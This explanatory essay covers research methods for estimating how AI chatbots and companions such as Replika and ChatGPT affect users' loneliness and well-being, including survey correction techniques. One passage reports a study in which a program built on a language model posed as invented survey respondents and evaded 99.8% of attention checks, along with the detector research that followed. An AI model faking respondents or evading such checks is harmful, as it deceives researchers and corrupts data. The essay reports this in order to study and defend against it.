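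Some researchers select posts about the problem they want to study. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) found that teenagers had often turned to Character.AI to cope with mental health struggles or a lack of support, and then described compulsive use and distress. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) extended this kind of work to many more forums but still drew over three times as many quotations from r/CharacterAI as from r/ChatGPT. Such collections are useful for learning how overreliance develops, but they can't show how common it is, because teenagers who use a chatbot briefly and forget about it rarely write about it.

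### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

OpenAI restored GPT-4o after protests in August 2025, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o from August 2025 to March 2026. The people posting valued their long history with the model, doubted that its replacements were adequate and objected to how OpenAI had handled the change. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) reports that some users compared losing the model to losing a friend.

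A hashtag asking OpenAI to keep GPT-4o attracts people who want to keep it, so its posts can show why they cared but not what share of GPT-4o's users felt that way. The campaign also made claims such as that GPT-4o's successors were cold. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that no published study had measured these claims, and tests them on the models. Its tests can show whether the chatbot's replies changed, but not how any change affected users.

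A single post can show the order of events, which counts cannot. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) summarises a post by someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one AI companion over more than a year, during a time of isolation and stress. After an update made the chatbot more distant, the person felt rejected, grieved and stopped using it. The post makes it plausible that the update caused the grief. It can't show whether the companion had eased the isolation or prolonged it, because nobody knows how that period would have gone without it. Estimating that requires comparing users with similar people who never had an AI companion, as a matched comparison of Replika users does.

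## Comparing people who use AI with people who do not

To estimate how companion users would have fared without AI, researchers can use other people, the same people at an earlier time, or both.

### Two groups, two years

Difference-in-differences compares the change over time among people who start using AI with the change among people who do not. For example, researchers could measure the share of posts that a classifier labels as lonely in the year before some people take up an AI companion and in the year after, then compare that change with the change among non-users over the same period.

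| | Year before | Year after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companion users | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 |
| Non-users | 1.0% | 1.4% | +0.4 |

In the second year, the users' share is 1.2 points higher than the non-users', but it was already 1.0 points higher before the users started using a companion. The share rose by 0.6 points among users and by 0.4 points among non-users. Subtracting the non-users' change from the users' gives a difference-in-differences estimate of 0.2 points.

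The difference between the two groups' changes equals the companion's effect only if the users' share would also have risen by 0.4 points without the companion. Researchers call this the parallel trends assumption. They can't test it directly because they can't observe the same users without the companion over the same period. The assumption also depends on whether the rise is measured in points or in percent. The non-users' share rose by 40%, and if the users' share would have risen by 40% too, it would have reached 2.8%. The actual figure of 2.6% would then mean that the companion made people slightly less lonely.

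Matching reduces this problem by choosing non-users who started at about the same level. It is hard to find pairs of people alike in hundreds of traits, so researchers usually match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a person with given traits becomes a user. Users and non-users with the same score are, on average, alike in the traits used to estimate it, but they may still differ in other traits.

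### Replika users on Reddit

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, combined the two methods to study Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion. They selected the 3,451 people who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep" in posts from January 2023 to February 2025 on r/replika, the largest forum for its users. They used the date of each person's first post or comment in any of seven Replika forums as their start date, and collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

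The researchers compared the Replika users with three control groups. One had posted in forums about chatbots such as ChatGPT, and another in forums about voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa. The third came from r/aww (cute animals) and r/movies and had not posted about AI assistants. These people had no start date, so the researchers gave each of them a placebo date, distributed over time in the same way as the Replika users' dates.

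The researchers calculated the propensity score from how much people posted, their 500 most common words, their LIWC scores, and how often their earlier posts showed loneliness, depression and similar states. They sorted people into 100 bands by score, then dropped people with extreme scores and bands with too few people. This left 70 bands with 1,984 Replika users, 5,849 people from the chatbot forums, 5,657 from the voice assistant forums and 6,770 from r/aww and r/movies. Matching reduced the largest difference between the groups on any trait from 0.42 standard deviations to 0.23, just under the researchers' limit of 0.25.

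The loneliness measure is the share of each person's posts and comments flagged by a classifier trained on posts from r/lonely. The table gives the results from the two methods, all of which are statistically significant.

| Control group | Matched difference, relative | Difference-in-differences, points |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot forums | 91% | 0.58 |
| Voice assistant forums | 106% | 0.58 |
| r/aww and r/movies | 63% | 0.44 |

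Loneliness language was up to twice as common among Replika users as among their controls, but the difference-in-differences estimates are only about half a percentage point. Both can be true because few posts contain such language. If it appears in 0.6% of one group's posts and 1.2% of the other's, the second rate is twice the first, but the gap is only 0.6 points. With that gap, someone who writes 200 posts and comments a year would write about one more containing loneliness language.

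The paper also reports a change for each group: +0.03 for Replika users and −0.43, −0.47 and −0.30 for the controls. It does not state the units, but the figures fit well as relative changes from the first year to the second. On that reading, loneliness language rose by only 3% among Replika users and fell by 30% to 47% among the controls. If the classifier flagged about 1.3% of every group's posts in the first year, the second-year share would be about 1.3% for Replika users and 0.7% for the chatbot group. This reproduces the gap of 0.6 points and most of the relative difference. The finding would then be that loneliness language declined among the controls but not among Replika users, rather than that Replika users became lonelier.

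Language suggesting suicidal thoughts was 28% to 52% more common among Replika users than among controls, and the difference-in-differences estimates ranged from 0.61 to 1.39 points. Replika users also focused more on other people in their writing, which Yuan and colleagues count as a possible benefit. For some outcomes, the two methods gave conflicting results. Compared with the voice assistant group, Replika users' depression language was 5% lower by matching (not statistically significant) but rose by 1.83 points by difference-in-differences. Compared with the chatbot group, they posted 18% more by matching, but difference-in-differences showed a significant fall in posting. The results for loneliness and suicidal language are more robust, since the effects had the same direction with both methods and in all three comparisons.

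### What the start date marks

The start date is when someone first posted about Replika, which may be long after they first used it. A person who had talked to a companion for two years before joining the forum counts as a non-user for the whole first year. If Replika had already changed that person, the comparison would not show that change.

People may also join the forum in response to an event. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) found that posts in Replika forums rose from 93 a day to 374 after Replika removed erotic role-play from the app in February 2023. The forums received 12,793 posts in January and February 2023, more than a quarter of the number of r/replika posts that Yuan and colleagues searched from a 25-month period, though the 12,793 includes posts from smaller forums. Many of the start dates in Yuan and colleagues' study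 may therefore fall in weeks when people had just lost part of a relationship. For those people, the year after the start date begins with a loss, and the study would attribute the resulting distress to using Replika.

People may also start using Replika because they are lonely. Suppose 1% of a man's posts usually express loneliness, and a break-up raises this to 4% for a month. He then starts using Replika. The share is 2.5% for the next six months and then returns to 1%, as it would have without Replika. His average is 1.25% for the year before he started and 1.75% for the year after. If he is matched to a control whose share stays at 1.25% in both years, difference-in-differences would attribute a rise of 0.5 percentage points to Replika, about the size of the published estimate.

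Matching can't remove this error, because it compares averages for the whole year before the start date and the break-up affects only the last month. Trends before the start date might reveal it. Yuan and colleagues plotted each group's outcomes and saw no systematic divergence before that date. But they judged this by eye, from smoothed curves on a logarithmic scale, and smoothing can flatten a rise in the last few weeks. A stricter check would estimate the gap between the groups, with a margin of error, for each month before the start date.

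### Loneliness or a new subject

A classifier trained on r/lonely learns which words and short phrases are common there. Posts about a companion, a partner or having nobody to talk to may contain the same phrases even if the writer is content. The classifiers for depression and suicidal thoughts were trained on r/depression and r/SuicideWatch, so they could also flag a post mourning a deleted Replika. Reported accuracy of about 90% on held-out posts doesn't rule out such errors, because telling r/lonely posts from others is easier than telling loneliness from talk about companionship.

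The design makes this worse. Yuan and colleagues collected people's entire Reddit timelines and mention no step that removes posts in the Replika forums. By definition, nobody had such posts before the start date. Suppose a user's other posts follow the controls and fall to 0.7% lonely, while a fifth of the user's posts are now in Replika forums, where the classifier flags 4%. The user's overall share is then

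0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 0.7% = 1.36%

which is about the level that the published figures imply. Topic alone could account for the whole result. It could also explain some of the fall in the chatbot and voice assistant groups, whose new posts were often about prompts or smart speakers and would have diluted their lonelier ones.

The researchers could use the data they already have to rerun the analysis without any posts from the AI forums, which would test whether the gap comes from the subject of those posts. If the gap disappeared, the classifiers were mostly detecting that people were writing about a new subject. If it remained, the evidence that something had changed in people's lives would be much stronger. AI may also have partly written some posts, which could change their tone.

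Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 people who used AI companions, 11 of whom listed Replika among them. Some said the companion helped them rehearse difficult conversations or feel heard. One said of having friends, "I feel like Replika is enough for me." These accounts make it plausible that a companion could replace human company for some people. They also support the other explanation, since one man had chosen a chatbot character that resembled his late girlfriend, and his loss came before the chatbot. The researchers recruited mostly from companion forums and interviewed only active users, so the interviews left out people who had tried a companion and given it up.

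The researchers accept that their study can't establish causality and that life events may have affected the results. The Reddit comparison establishes that people who write about their Replika express more loneliness than similar posters do, but not how much of the difference Replika caused.

### A four-week randomised trial

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when people choose whether to use AI. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined a way of communicating (typing, speaking to a neutral voice or speaking to an engaging voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or the person's choice). Of 2,539 people recruited, 981 completed the trial.

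Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely (0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4) and socialised slightly less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because the trial compared different ways of using it and had no group that didn't use it. The season or a holiday might have had the same effect.

Those differences were small. People who spoke to ChatGPT ended up 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people who typed. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than people who chose their own topics. Loneliness had a standard deviation of 0.77 points at the start, so all these effects are around 0.05 standard deviations, half the size of the effect in the deactivation experiment.

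The estimates hold daily minutes constant, which weakens random assignment's protection against confounding. People typed for an average of 4.4 minutes a day but talked to the engaging voice for 6.2. If the voice makes people spend more time with the AI, and that time makes them lonelier, then comparing people with equal minutes leaves out part of the voice's effect.

The trial's most quoted result is that heavier users ended up lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But the amount of time people spent using it was not randomly assigned. Phang and colleagues, who analysed the same trial, found that people with less social contact at the start tended to use ChatGPT more. Adjusting for people's starting scores helps, but it can't account for things that happen during the trial, such as a friend moving away in the second week.

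They also compared the text of the conversations with the questionnaires. People who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional signals in their messages, which is evidence that the text reflects something real. The classifiers also found more emotional signals from people assigned to personal topics than from the others, as expected from prompts such as "Help me reflect on my most treasured memory". But on the questionnaire, these people were less emotionally dependent on ChatGPT than people who chose their own topics. An index that treated emotional language as a sign of dependence would have ranked these two groups in the wrong order.

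The trial also shows how much selection can matter. In ordinary use, most of the emotional signals appeared three to ten times as often in voice conversations as in typed ones. When the trial randomly assigned people to voice or text, voice users showed no clear sign of being more emotional, and Fang and colleagues found the most signals among those who typed. Phang and colleagues conclude that people looking for emotional engagement choose voice, a pattern that a study of ChatGPT's ordinary logs alone would probably have mistaken for an effect of voice.

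Adding a group that doesn't use a chatbot would let a study measure the effect of using one. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The trial found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. With about 90 people in each group, however, it could easily miss effects smaller than about 0.4 standard deviations, unless it gained precision by adjusting for people's starting scores.

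Mitchell and colleagues describe other problems with trials. People have to use the chatbot on a schedule, many drop out, and those willing to take part are unusual. In the four-week trial, 61% of recruits did not finish. If people who disliked typing to ChatGPT left the typing group while others stayed, the groups would no longer be alike. Four weeks may also be too short to detect slow changes, such as a friendship fading.

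### Removed features, bans and outages

Researchers call it a natural experiment when a company or government changes people's access to AI for reasons unrelated to how those people feel. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, partly because minors could reach sexual content. The company then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that used to flirt abruptly began changing the subject. On 24 March, the company let users who had signed up before February restore the old version.

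De Freitas and colleagues compared posts in Replika forums from January and February 2023, before and after a change to the app. Before the change, about 24 posts a day were positive and 23 were negative. Afterwards, 60 were positive and 141 were negative. The share of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 0.13% to 0.65%, though only four posts mentioned them before the change.

The researchers used two comparisons to rule out other causes. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points after the change to Replika but fell by 1 point around the same date in 2022, giving a difference-in-differences estimate of 12 points. A comparison with another Replika update, in June 2023, gave an estimate of 15 points. They also read 100 posts that the classifier had labelled as sad, of which 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 60 linked it to the change in the companion.

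The timing and the reasons people gave in their posts are good evidence that the change upset many of them. But the number of posts per day quadrupled, and the newcomers may have come to the forum because they were upset. De Freitas and colleagues say that this part of their work can't establish causation. They added an experiment in which 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Participants' expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 when the companion turned cold, 39 when it turned cold but they could go back to the old version, and 8 when nothing changed. Their reactions to a real loss may be stronger or weaker than they predicted.

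Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Disrupted Companionship*, extended this approach to many events. They listed 30 occasions between February 2023 and May 2026 when a company shut down, restricted or changed an AI companion. For 19 of them they had enough Reddit data, about 7.1 million posts and comments from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. For each event they fitted

score on day t = baseline + trend × t + control forums + jump + new trend × days since the event

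where the control forums, r/movies, r/mentalhealth and r/alexa, account for changes across Reddit in general. The model estimates all the events together, so that an event with few posts borrows information from the others.

On the day of the event, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts jumped on average, and grief language became more intense. Reactions tended to be worse when the event removed something the relationship had depended on, and when the company offered no help, such as a way to export old conversations. With 19 events, it is hard to separate the effects of these factors from those of other differences between the events.

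The researchers' choice of events also favours finding distress. They included a change only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction or the companion had disappeared altogether. The average jump therefore leaves out updates that nobody minded, and would be too high as a forecast for the next update. They also used the same classifiers as Yuan and colleagues on posts from the companions' own forums, where "I lost her" may refer to a software update.

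These studies measure the effect of suddenly losing a companion chatbot. We can't infer the effect of having one from this, because someone who mourns a chatbot may have been lonelier with it than without it, or much better off.

National bans affect everyone in a country, including people who never post, and neighbouring countries can serve as controls. In Italy, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after an order from the same authority. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output fell by about half for two working days and then recovered, while use of tools to get around the block rose. The ban was a weak test of life without AI because people could evade it, few people relied on ChatGPT in spring 2023, and a month is a short time for loneliness to change.

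Chatbot outages are more frequent, and because they are usually accidents, their timing has little to do with users' moods. A researcher could compare the moods of heavy and light users during one. But an outage lasts only hours, and many posts written then would be complaints about it. This design can detect irritation, and perhaps dependence, but not a slow change in well-being. New model releases, which Dai and colleagues used as break points in forum trends, leave no comparison group among a chatbot's users.

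### From users to a population

A substantial effect on users can be hard to see in a national average. Suppose 10% of adults are heavy users and AI lowers their well-being by 0.2 standard deviations, twice the size of the loneliness effect in the deactivation experiment. The population average then falls by 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 standard deviations. On a scale from 0 to 10 with a standard deviation of 2, that is 0.04 points.

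The usual formula for the number of respondents needed in each of two survey waves is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

where d is the change in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% significance level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real change. For d = 0.02, n is about 39,000. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Share of heavy users | Effect on each of them | Change in population average | Respondents per wave |
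|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 39,000 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 | 1,600 |

The OECD's preferred sample is 5,000 people, enough to reliably detect a change of about 0.06 standard deviations. A survey that follows the same people over time could detect a change of 0.02 with about 7,800 participants, if their answers correlate 0.8 between waves. Either survey would show only that the average had changed, and a change that small could come from inflation, an election or a bad flu season.

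Comparing heavy users directly with everyone else takes a hundred times fewer people. The difference between the groups is 0.2 standard deviations instead of 0.02, so the formula gives about 390 people per group. But this comparison brings back the problem of selection.

A small change in a country's average distress can still affect many people. Suppose 25 million of a country's 250 million adults use AI, and 10% of those users would be in severe distress without it. If AI raises the users' distress scores by 0.2 standard deviations and the scores follow a bell curve, about 14% of users would be above the same cutoff. That is about a million more people in severe distress, but if AI didn't affect anyone else, the average for all adults would rise by only 0.02 standard deviations.

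### When AI also affects non-users

Difference-in-differences assumes that AI does not affect the comparison group. Suppose everyone's well-being would have stayed at 6.0 without AI, and that half the population starts using it. Users' well-being falls to 5.8, and non-users' falls to 5.9 because friends who now confide in a chatbot call them less often.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
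| Users | 6.0 | 5.8 | −0.2 |
| Non-users | 6.0 | 5.9 | −0.1 |

The estimate is −0.1, which is half the real harm to users and leaves out the harm to non-users. The population has lost 0.15 points on average. If non-users had instead gained 0.1, perhaps because their friends had become less demanding, the estimate would be −0.3 and the population would have lost only 0.05. A larger sample wouldn't help, because the error comes from subtracting the change among non-users.

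To measure how AI affects non-users, researchers need groups that have little contact with each other, such as schools or towns. They could offer a chatbot to half the pupils in some randomly chosen schools and to nobody in the other schools. Pupils who get no offer in the chosen schools differ from pupils in the other schools only in what their classmates received, so any difference in well-being is a spillover. The main limit is the number of schools. Twenty schools with 500 pupils each give much less information than 10,000 unconnected pupils, because pupils in the same school share teachers and are affected by the same events.

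On Reddit, AI users and controls read the same threads, so a control in r/movies may be replying to someone who uses an AI companion. Researchers can seldom tell from public posts who knows whom offline, where most of the effects on friends and families would occur.

### Running out of non-users

The comparison group is shrinking. About half of US adults already use chatbots, and people who never post about AI may still use it. Many people also read AI-written answers in search results without opening a chatbot. If half the people in a control group use AI without the researchers knowing, and it affects them in the same way, a real effect of 0.1 standard deviations appears as 0.05. The people who still avoid AI may also resemble users less each year.

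Researchers can compare people who started using AI early with people who started later, using the later group as controls until they begin. This works well as long as researchers don't use the early group as controls afterwards. Suppose AI lowers well-being by 0.1 points in a person's first year of use and by 0.3 in total by the second. In the year when the later group starts, its well-being falls by 0.1, while the early group's falls by a further 0.2. Subtracting the early group's change from the later group's gives +0.1, so AI appears to have improved the later group's well-being. Many standard regressions with staggered start dates include such comparisons without showing them. Leaving them out solves the problem, but then the usable data end when the last group starts.

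Once nearly everyone uses AI, researchers can still compare heavier users with lighter ones or randomly assign some people to stop for a while. However, the people who stop will already have spent years getting used to AI.

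## Correcting text estimates with survey answers

If a classifier mistakes posts about an AI companion for signs of loneliness, as may have happened in the study of Replika users, researchers can't tell from the posts alone. They can find out by asking some of the writers how they feel. If they pick those writers at random, they can also use the answers to correct the average score of the rest.

### Adding back the average error

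Suppose a million people write on a platform, and a researcher has a text score from 0 to 10 for each of them. The scores average 6.4. The researcher draws 1,000 of these writers at random and asks them a standard question about their lives. Their scores average 6.5 and their answers 6.1, so the scores run 0.4 too high. Subtracting 0.4 from 6.4 gives a corrected estimate of 6.0. In general,

estimate = average score of all writers + average of (answer − score) among surveyed writers

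*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) named the method and extended it to other quantities, such as medians and regression coefficients. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the method's formula for an average is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

The terms can be rearranged:

estimate = average answer + (average score of all writers − average score of surveyed writers)

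This gives 6.1 + (6.4 − 6.5) = 6.0 again. The 6.1 comes from the survey, and the text contributes only the adjustment of −0.1, because the 1,000 writers happened to sound slightly happier than the million. A scorer that scored everyone three points too high would give the same estimate.

### When the text narrows the interval

The corrected estimate has a margin of error of

1.96 × √(variance of (answer − score) ÷ n + variance of scores ÷ N)

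where n is the 1,000 surveyed writers and N is the million. With so many writers, the second term hardly matters. The margin for the survey alone is 1.96 × √(variance of answers ÷ n). The text therefore helps only if the differences between answers and scores vary less than the answers do.

How much the text improves a survey estimate depends on r, the correlation between individual people's text scores and survey answers. If the scores are on the right scale, 1,000 answers plus the text give as precise an estimate as 1,000 ÷ (1 − r²) answers alone. The table assumes that answers have a standard deviation of two points. The last column shows how many AI users and how many non-users a study would have to survey for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points between them.

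| Correlation (r) | Margin with 1,000 answers | Equivalent answers without text | Answers needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±0.124 | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| 0.27 | ±0.119 | 1,080 | 1,450 |
| 0.57 | ±0.102 | 1,480 | 1,060 |

Bonner and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.27 for happiness using Facebook posts, and Kjell and colleagues cite a higher figure, 0.57, for social media. At 0.27, the posts of a million people add about as much information as 80 extra survey answers.

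Badly scaled scores can make the estimate worse. If the scores vary as much as the answers and the correlation is 0.27, the margin grows to ±0.150. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, describe a remedy, which is to multiply the text adjustment by a number λ between 0 and 1:

estimate = average answer + λ × (average score of all writers − average score of surveyed writers)

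Setting λ to 0 ignores the text. Here the best λ is 0.27, which brings the margin back to ±0.119 and makes the estimate 6.07. Song and colleagues cite a proof that, for data that follow a bell curve, even this version beats the survey alone only if the correlation is greater than 1 ÷ √(n − 2). That threshold is 0.03 for 1,000 surveyed writers but 0.24 for 20, so posts would add almost nothing to a survey of 20 people in one town.

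### Uses so far

Researchers have applied the method to well-being questions and to text, but mostly not to both together. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, applied it to 83 questions from two large American surveys, one on opinions and one on health. They predicted people's answers from traits such as age, education and occupation, and averaged the predictions over more than three million people in a Census Bureau survey that doesn't ask these questions. With models trained on earlier years of the same surveys, the average gain was equivalent to adding 12% more respondents to the health survey and 7.5% more to the opinion survey. For mental health, it was typically 4% to 6%. Predictions from language models gave gains below 3%.

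Posts would improve on this only if they contained information about well-being that age, income and education don't, and Bonner and colleagues found little. Wei and Zhu also found that gains were usually smaller for differences between groups than for averages, so comparisons of AI users with non-users would probably gain less.

Research on text usually uses human ratings instead of survey answers. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the method to evaluate text with a few human ratings and many automatic ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that even accurate labels can bias the statistics calculated from them, and recommends accounting for labeling errors. Human raters can correct a scorer that misses sarcasm, but correcting the expression gap takes answers from the writers themselves, because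 raters see only what a person wrote.

### What the correction repairs

Correcting a text index with survey answers removes three of the four gaps between the index and a population's well-being: machine text, scoring error and the expression gap. If someone starts polishing posts with a chatbot and their score rises from 6.0 to 6.5 while their survey answer stays at 6, the extra half point appears in the difference between score and answer, so the correction removes it without the researcher needing to know which gap caused it.

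A study of AI needs separate corrections for users and non-users. Suppose the two groups are equally large and both have a true average happiness of 6.0, but the text scores are 0.6 too high for users and 0.2 too high for non-users. A single correction of 0.4 leaves users at 6.2 and non-users at 5.8, so AI seems to make people happier. Correcting each group by its own error puts both at 6.0.

Survey answers can't correct the error from automated accounts, because there is no person to survey. If one account in twenty is automated and these accounts score two points higher than people on average, they raise the average score by 0.1, and the estimate rises with it. Researchers have to remove them before averaging.

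Researchers also have to train the scorer on answers from people who aren't in the correction sample. If they use the same 1,000 answers for both training and correction, the scorer's errors look smaller than they are, and Song and colleagues found that the resulting intervals are too narrow. Researchers with no other data can divide the 1,000 answers into ten groups and score each group with a model trained on the other nine.

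### People who don't answer

The estimate of 6.0 describes only people who write on the platform. Post-stratification can't correct for leaving out people who don't, if they feel different from writers of the same age and income.

Refusal is harder to deal with, because the method assumes that the surveyed writers are a random sample. Suppose unhappy writers are more willing to take part, and participants' answers average 0.3 points below those of all writers. Participants' text scores will be lower too, so the adjustment will remove some of the error, but only a fraction of about r², where r is the correlation between text scores and survey answers. It removes 0.02 of the 0.3 points if r is 0.27, and about 0.1 if r is 0.57. Song and colleagues show that when the chance of observing an answer depends on the answer itself, every version of the method is biased, as is the survey alone.

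People's willingness to share their text seems to be related to how they feel. In the Character.AI study, less happy users were more likely to donate their logs. In *Donate or Create?*, a 2025 study of emotional posts, researchers asked some people to share their own real posts and others to make posts up. Far more people declined to share real posts than to make them up, often for privacy reasons. People asked for a real post about an emotional event were more likely to finish if the emotion was joy.

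### Between surveys

Text is useful mainly because it covers months without surveys, but for those months researchers have to reuse a correction from an earlier survey. Suppose the text scores are 0.4 too high in January and 0.6 too high in June, because more people are polishing their posts by then. If the June scores average 6.6, the January correction gives 6.2, although the writers' true average is 6.0.

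Spreading the 1,000 interviews over the year gives about 83 a month. With a correlation of 0.27, one month's correction has a margin of error of ±0.4 points, so researchers would need to average several months to detect a slow drift. After a sudden change, such as a new chatbot model that rewrites posts in a warmer tone, they would need to run an extra survey right away.

A long-running panel that asked its members about their lives in 2021 could now ask them for permission to link their answers to their posts from that year. This would give a corrected baseline from before ChatGPT for the members who are still in the panel and still have their accounts.

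### Survey answers that come from AI

The correction depends on people answering the surveys themselves. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes online surveys using OpenAI's o4-mini. Each time, it took on an invented age, income and education, remembered its earlier answers, and typed its replies key by key, with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, the questions researchers use to catch bots and careless people. The simulated typing also makes typing records weaker evidence that a person wrote a text.

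Westwood showed that such fraud is possible but acknowledges that nobody has measured precisely how common it is. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tried to measure its prevalence among 5,200 respondents from ten recruitment platforms. A detector flagged 11% to 16% of responses on Mechanical Turk and at most 1% on every other platform, and the flagged answers looked more like those of traditional bots than of language models. Differences between platforms in the quality of human responses were a much larger problem.

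The survey company Prolific funded that study and built the detector. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the detector correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people. With only 125 AI surveys in the test, the detector could still miss about 2% of AI surveys in general. Most of those tested came from ordinary commercial chatbots, which may be easier to catch than a program built to avoid detection. Westwood objects that outsiders can't test the tool.

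In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argue that completing one survey is far easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks devices and behaviour over time. They also point out that Westwood hasn't released the program's code. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply, and two of its five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. Their argument is still a good one for linked studies, because a researcher who invites accounts with years of posts is unlikely to reach a fake respondent created last week.

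Real people who ask a chatbot for help are more common. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a study in which 34% of participants on a large platform said they had used language models to answer open-ended questions. In a pilot described in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. This is a drawback of asking people to describe their lives in their own words. A rating from 0 to 10 takes one click, so people have less reason to use a chatbot for it.

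The correction needs answers from real people, so AI cannot replace the respondents altogether. Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, found that simulated respondents tend to exaggerate the differences between demographic groups. If they did the same for AI users and non-users, they would create the effect that researchers are looking for.

### Careless people and panels recruited by post

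Some people click through surveys quickly for the money. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* with its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, says that they tend to give positive answers such as "yes", which could create a false link between AI use and distress. Suppose that 9,900 of 10,000 respondents answer honestly. Of these, 10% use AI daily and 10% are depressed, and the two are unrelated. The other 100 respondents say yes to both questions. Then 199 of the 1,090 apparent daily users, or 18%, seem depressed, compared with 10% of everyone else. Careless answers from 1% of respondents have doubled daily users' apparent odds of depression. The survey of 20,847 adults mentioned earlier found odds only 30% higher, although nothing shows that careless answers caused that result.

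Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, found that removing bogus respondents generally improves the data but that no single method does so reliably. Pew avoids most of the problem by drawing home addresses at random and inviting people by post, so nobody can sign themselves up for its panel or open several accounts. Members take fewer than two surveys a month on average and earn about $11 for each, so Kennedy estimates that someone who used AI to answer them all would make about $22 a month. On sites that anyone can join, five fake accounts could in theory earn $30,000.

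Panels like this are expensive, and few people end up in them. In February 2026, 87% of the panel members Pew invited completed the survey, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or had left it (Pew Research Center, 2026). If the other 97% were on average 0.2 points less happy than the respondents, the panel's unweighted average would be 0.19 points too high.

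### What one survey can establish

A survey at a single point in time can show how many people use chatbots, who they are and how they feel. In June 2026 Pew asked 3,488 panel members about people who turn to chatbots for social and mental health support, and more of them thought chatbots hurt these people than thought chatbots help them (Yam 2026, *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them*). This is good evidence about public opinion but poor evidence about how chatbots affect their users, because the respondents were mostly judging other people's experiences.

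Percentages from such surveys are easy to misread. In the study that Gawel describes, almost half of the severely distressed AI users had turned to AI for support, but the share of support seekers who are severely distressed could be much lower. For example, if 100 of every 1,000 users are severely distressed and 50 of them seek support from AI, but 320 users in total do so, only about 16% of the people seeking support are severely distressed.

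Linked posts can add the history that a single survey lacks. If heavy chatbot users report more loneliness in 2026, researchers can check whether the same people already sounded lonelier in their 2021 posts. If they did, chatbots probably didn't cause the whole difference. The 2021 scores may have a different error from the 2026 scores, though, and researchers would need survey answers from 2021 to find out.

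### Consent and privacy

A file that links posts to survey answers reveals more than the posts or the answers alone. Even if the posts are public and the survey is anonymous, the linked file shows which account's owner reported being depressed. Removing the names doesn't help much if the posts stay in the file, because anyone can search for their exact words.

A task force of the American Association for Public Opinion Research argues in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* that consent and data protection have to cover what AI can infer from people's data and how others may reuse it (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026). Standard survey consent forms don't cover this. For example, the form Reddit used for the study in *How Conversational Structure and Style Shape Online Community Experiences* (2025) asks people to agree to the processing of their survey responses and refers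 them to its privacy policy. A study that links survey answers to people's posts or chats would also have to tell participants which ones it will collect, from what dates, and that a model will estimate their mood from this text.

People often agree to consent forms without reading them. *Building the Ipseome* (2026) collected people's descriptions of themselves for publication, and its survey checked that they understood this. They could continue only after choosing the statement that their data would be available for public download. A check like this probably makes some people drop out, and if those people are the most distressed, it improves consent but increases selection bias.

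To limit the bias from people who refuse to have their posts linked to their survey answers, researchers can ask the well-being questions first and request permission afterwards. They can then check whether people who refuse are happier or unhappier than those who agree.

The method needs very little personal data. A platform could score the posts and give researchers the average score for all million writers and individual scores for the 1,000 who agreed to take part. The researchers would never see any text, but they also couldn't check the scorer's mistakes or rescore the posts with a better model. The platform would still be estimating the mood of 999,000 people without asking their permission.
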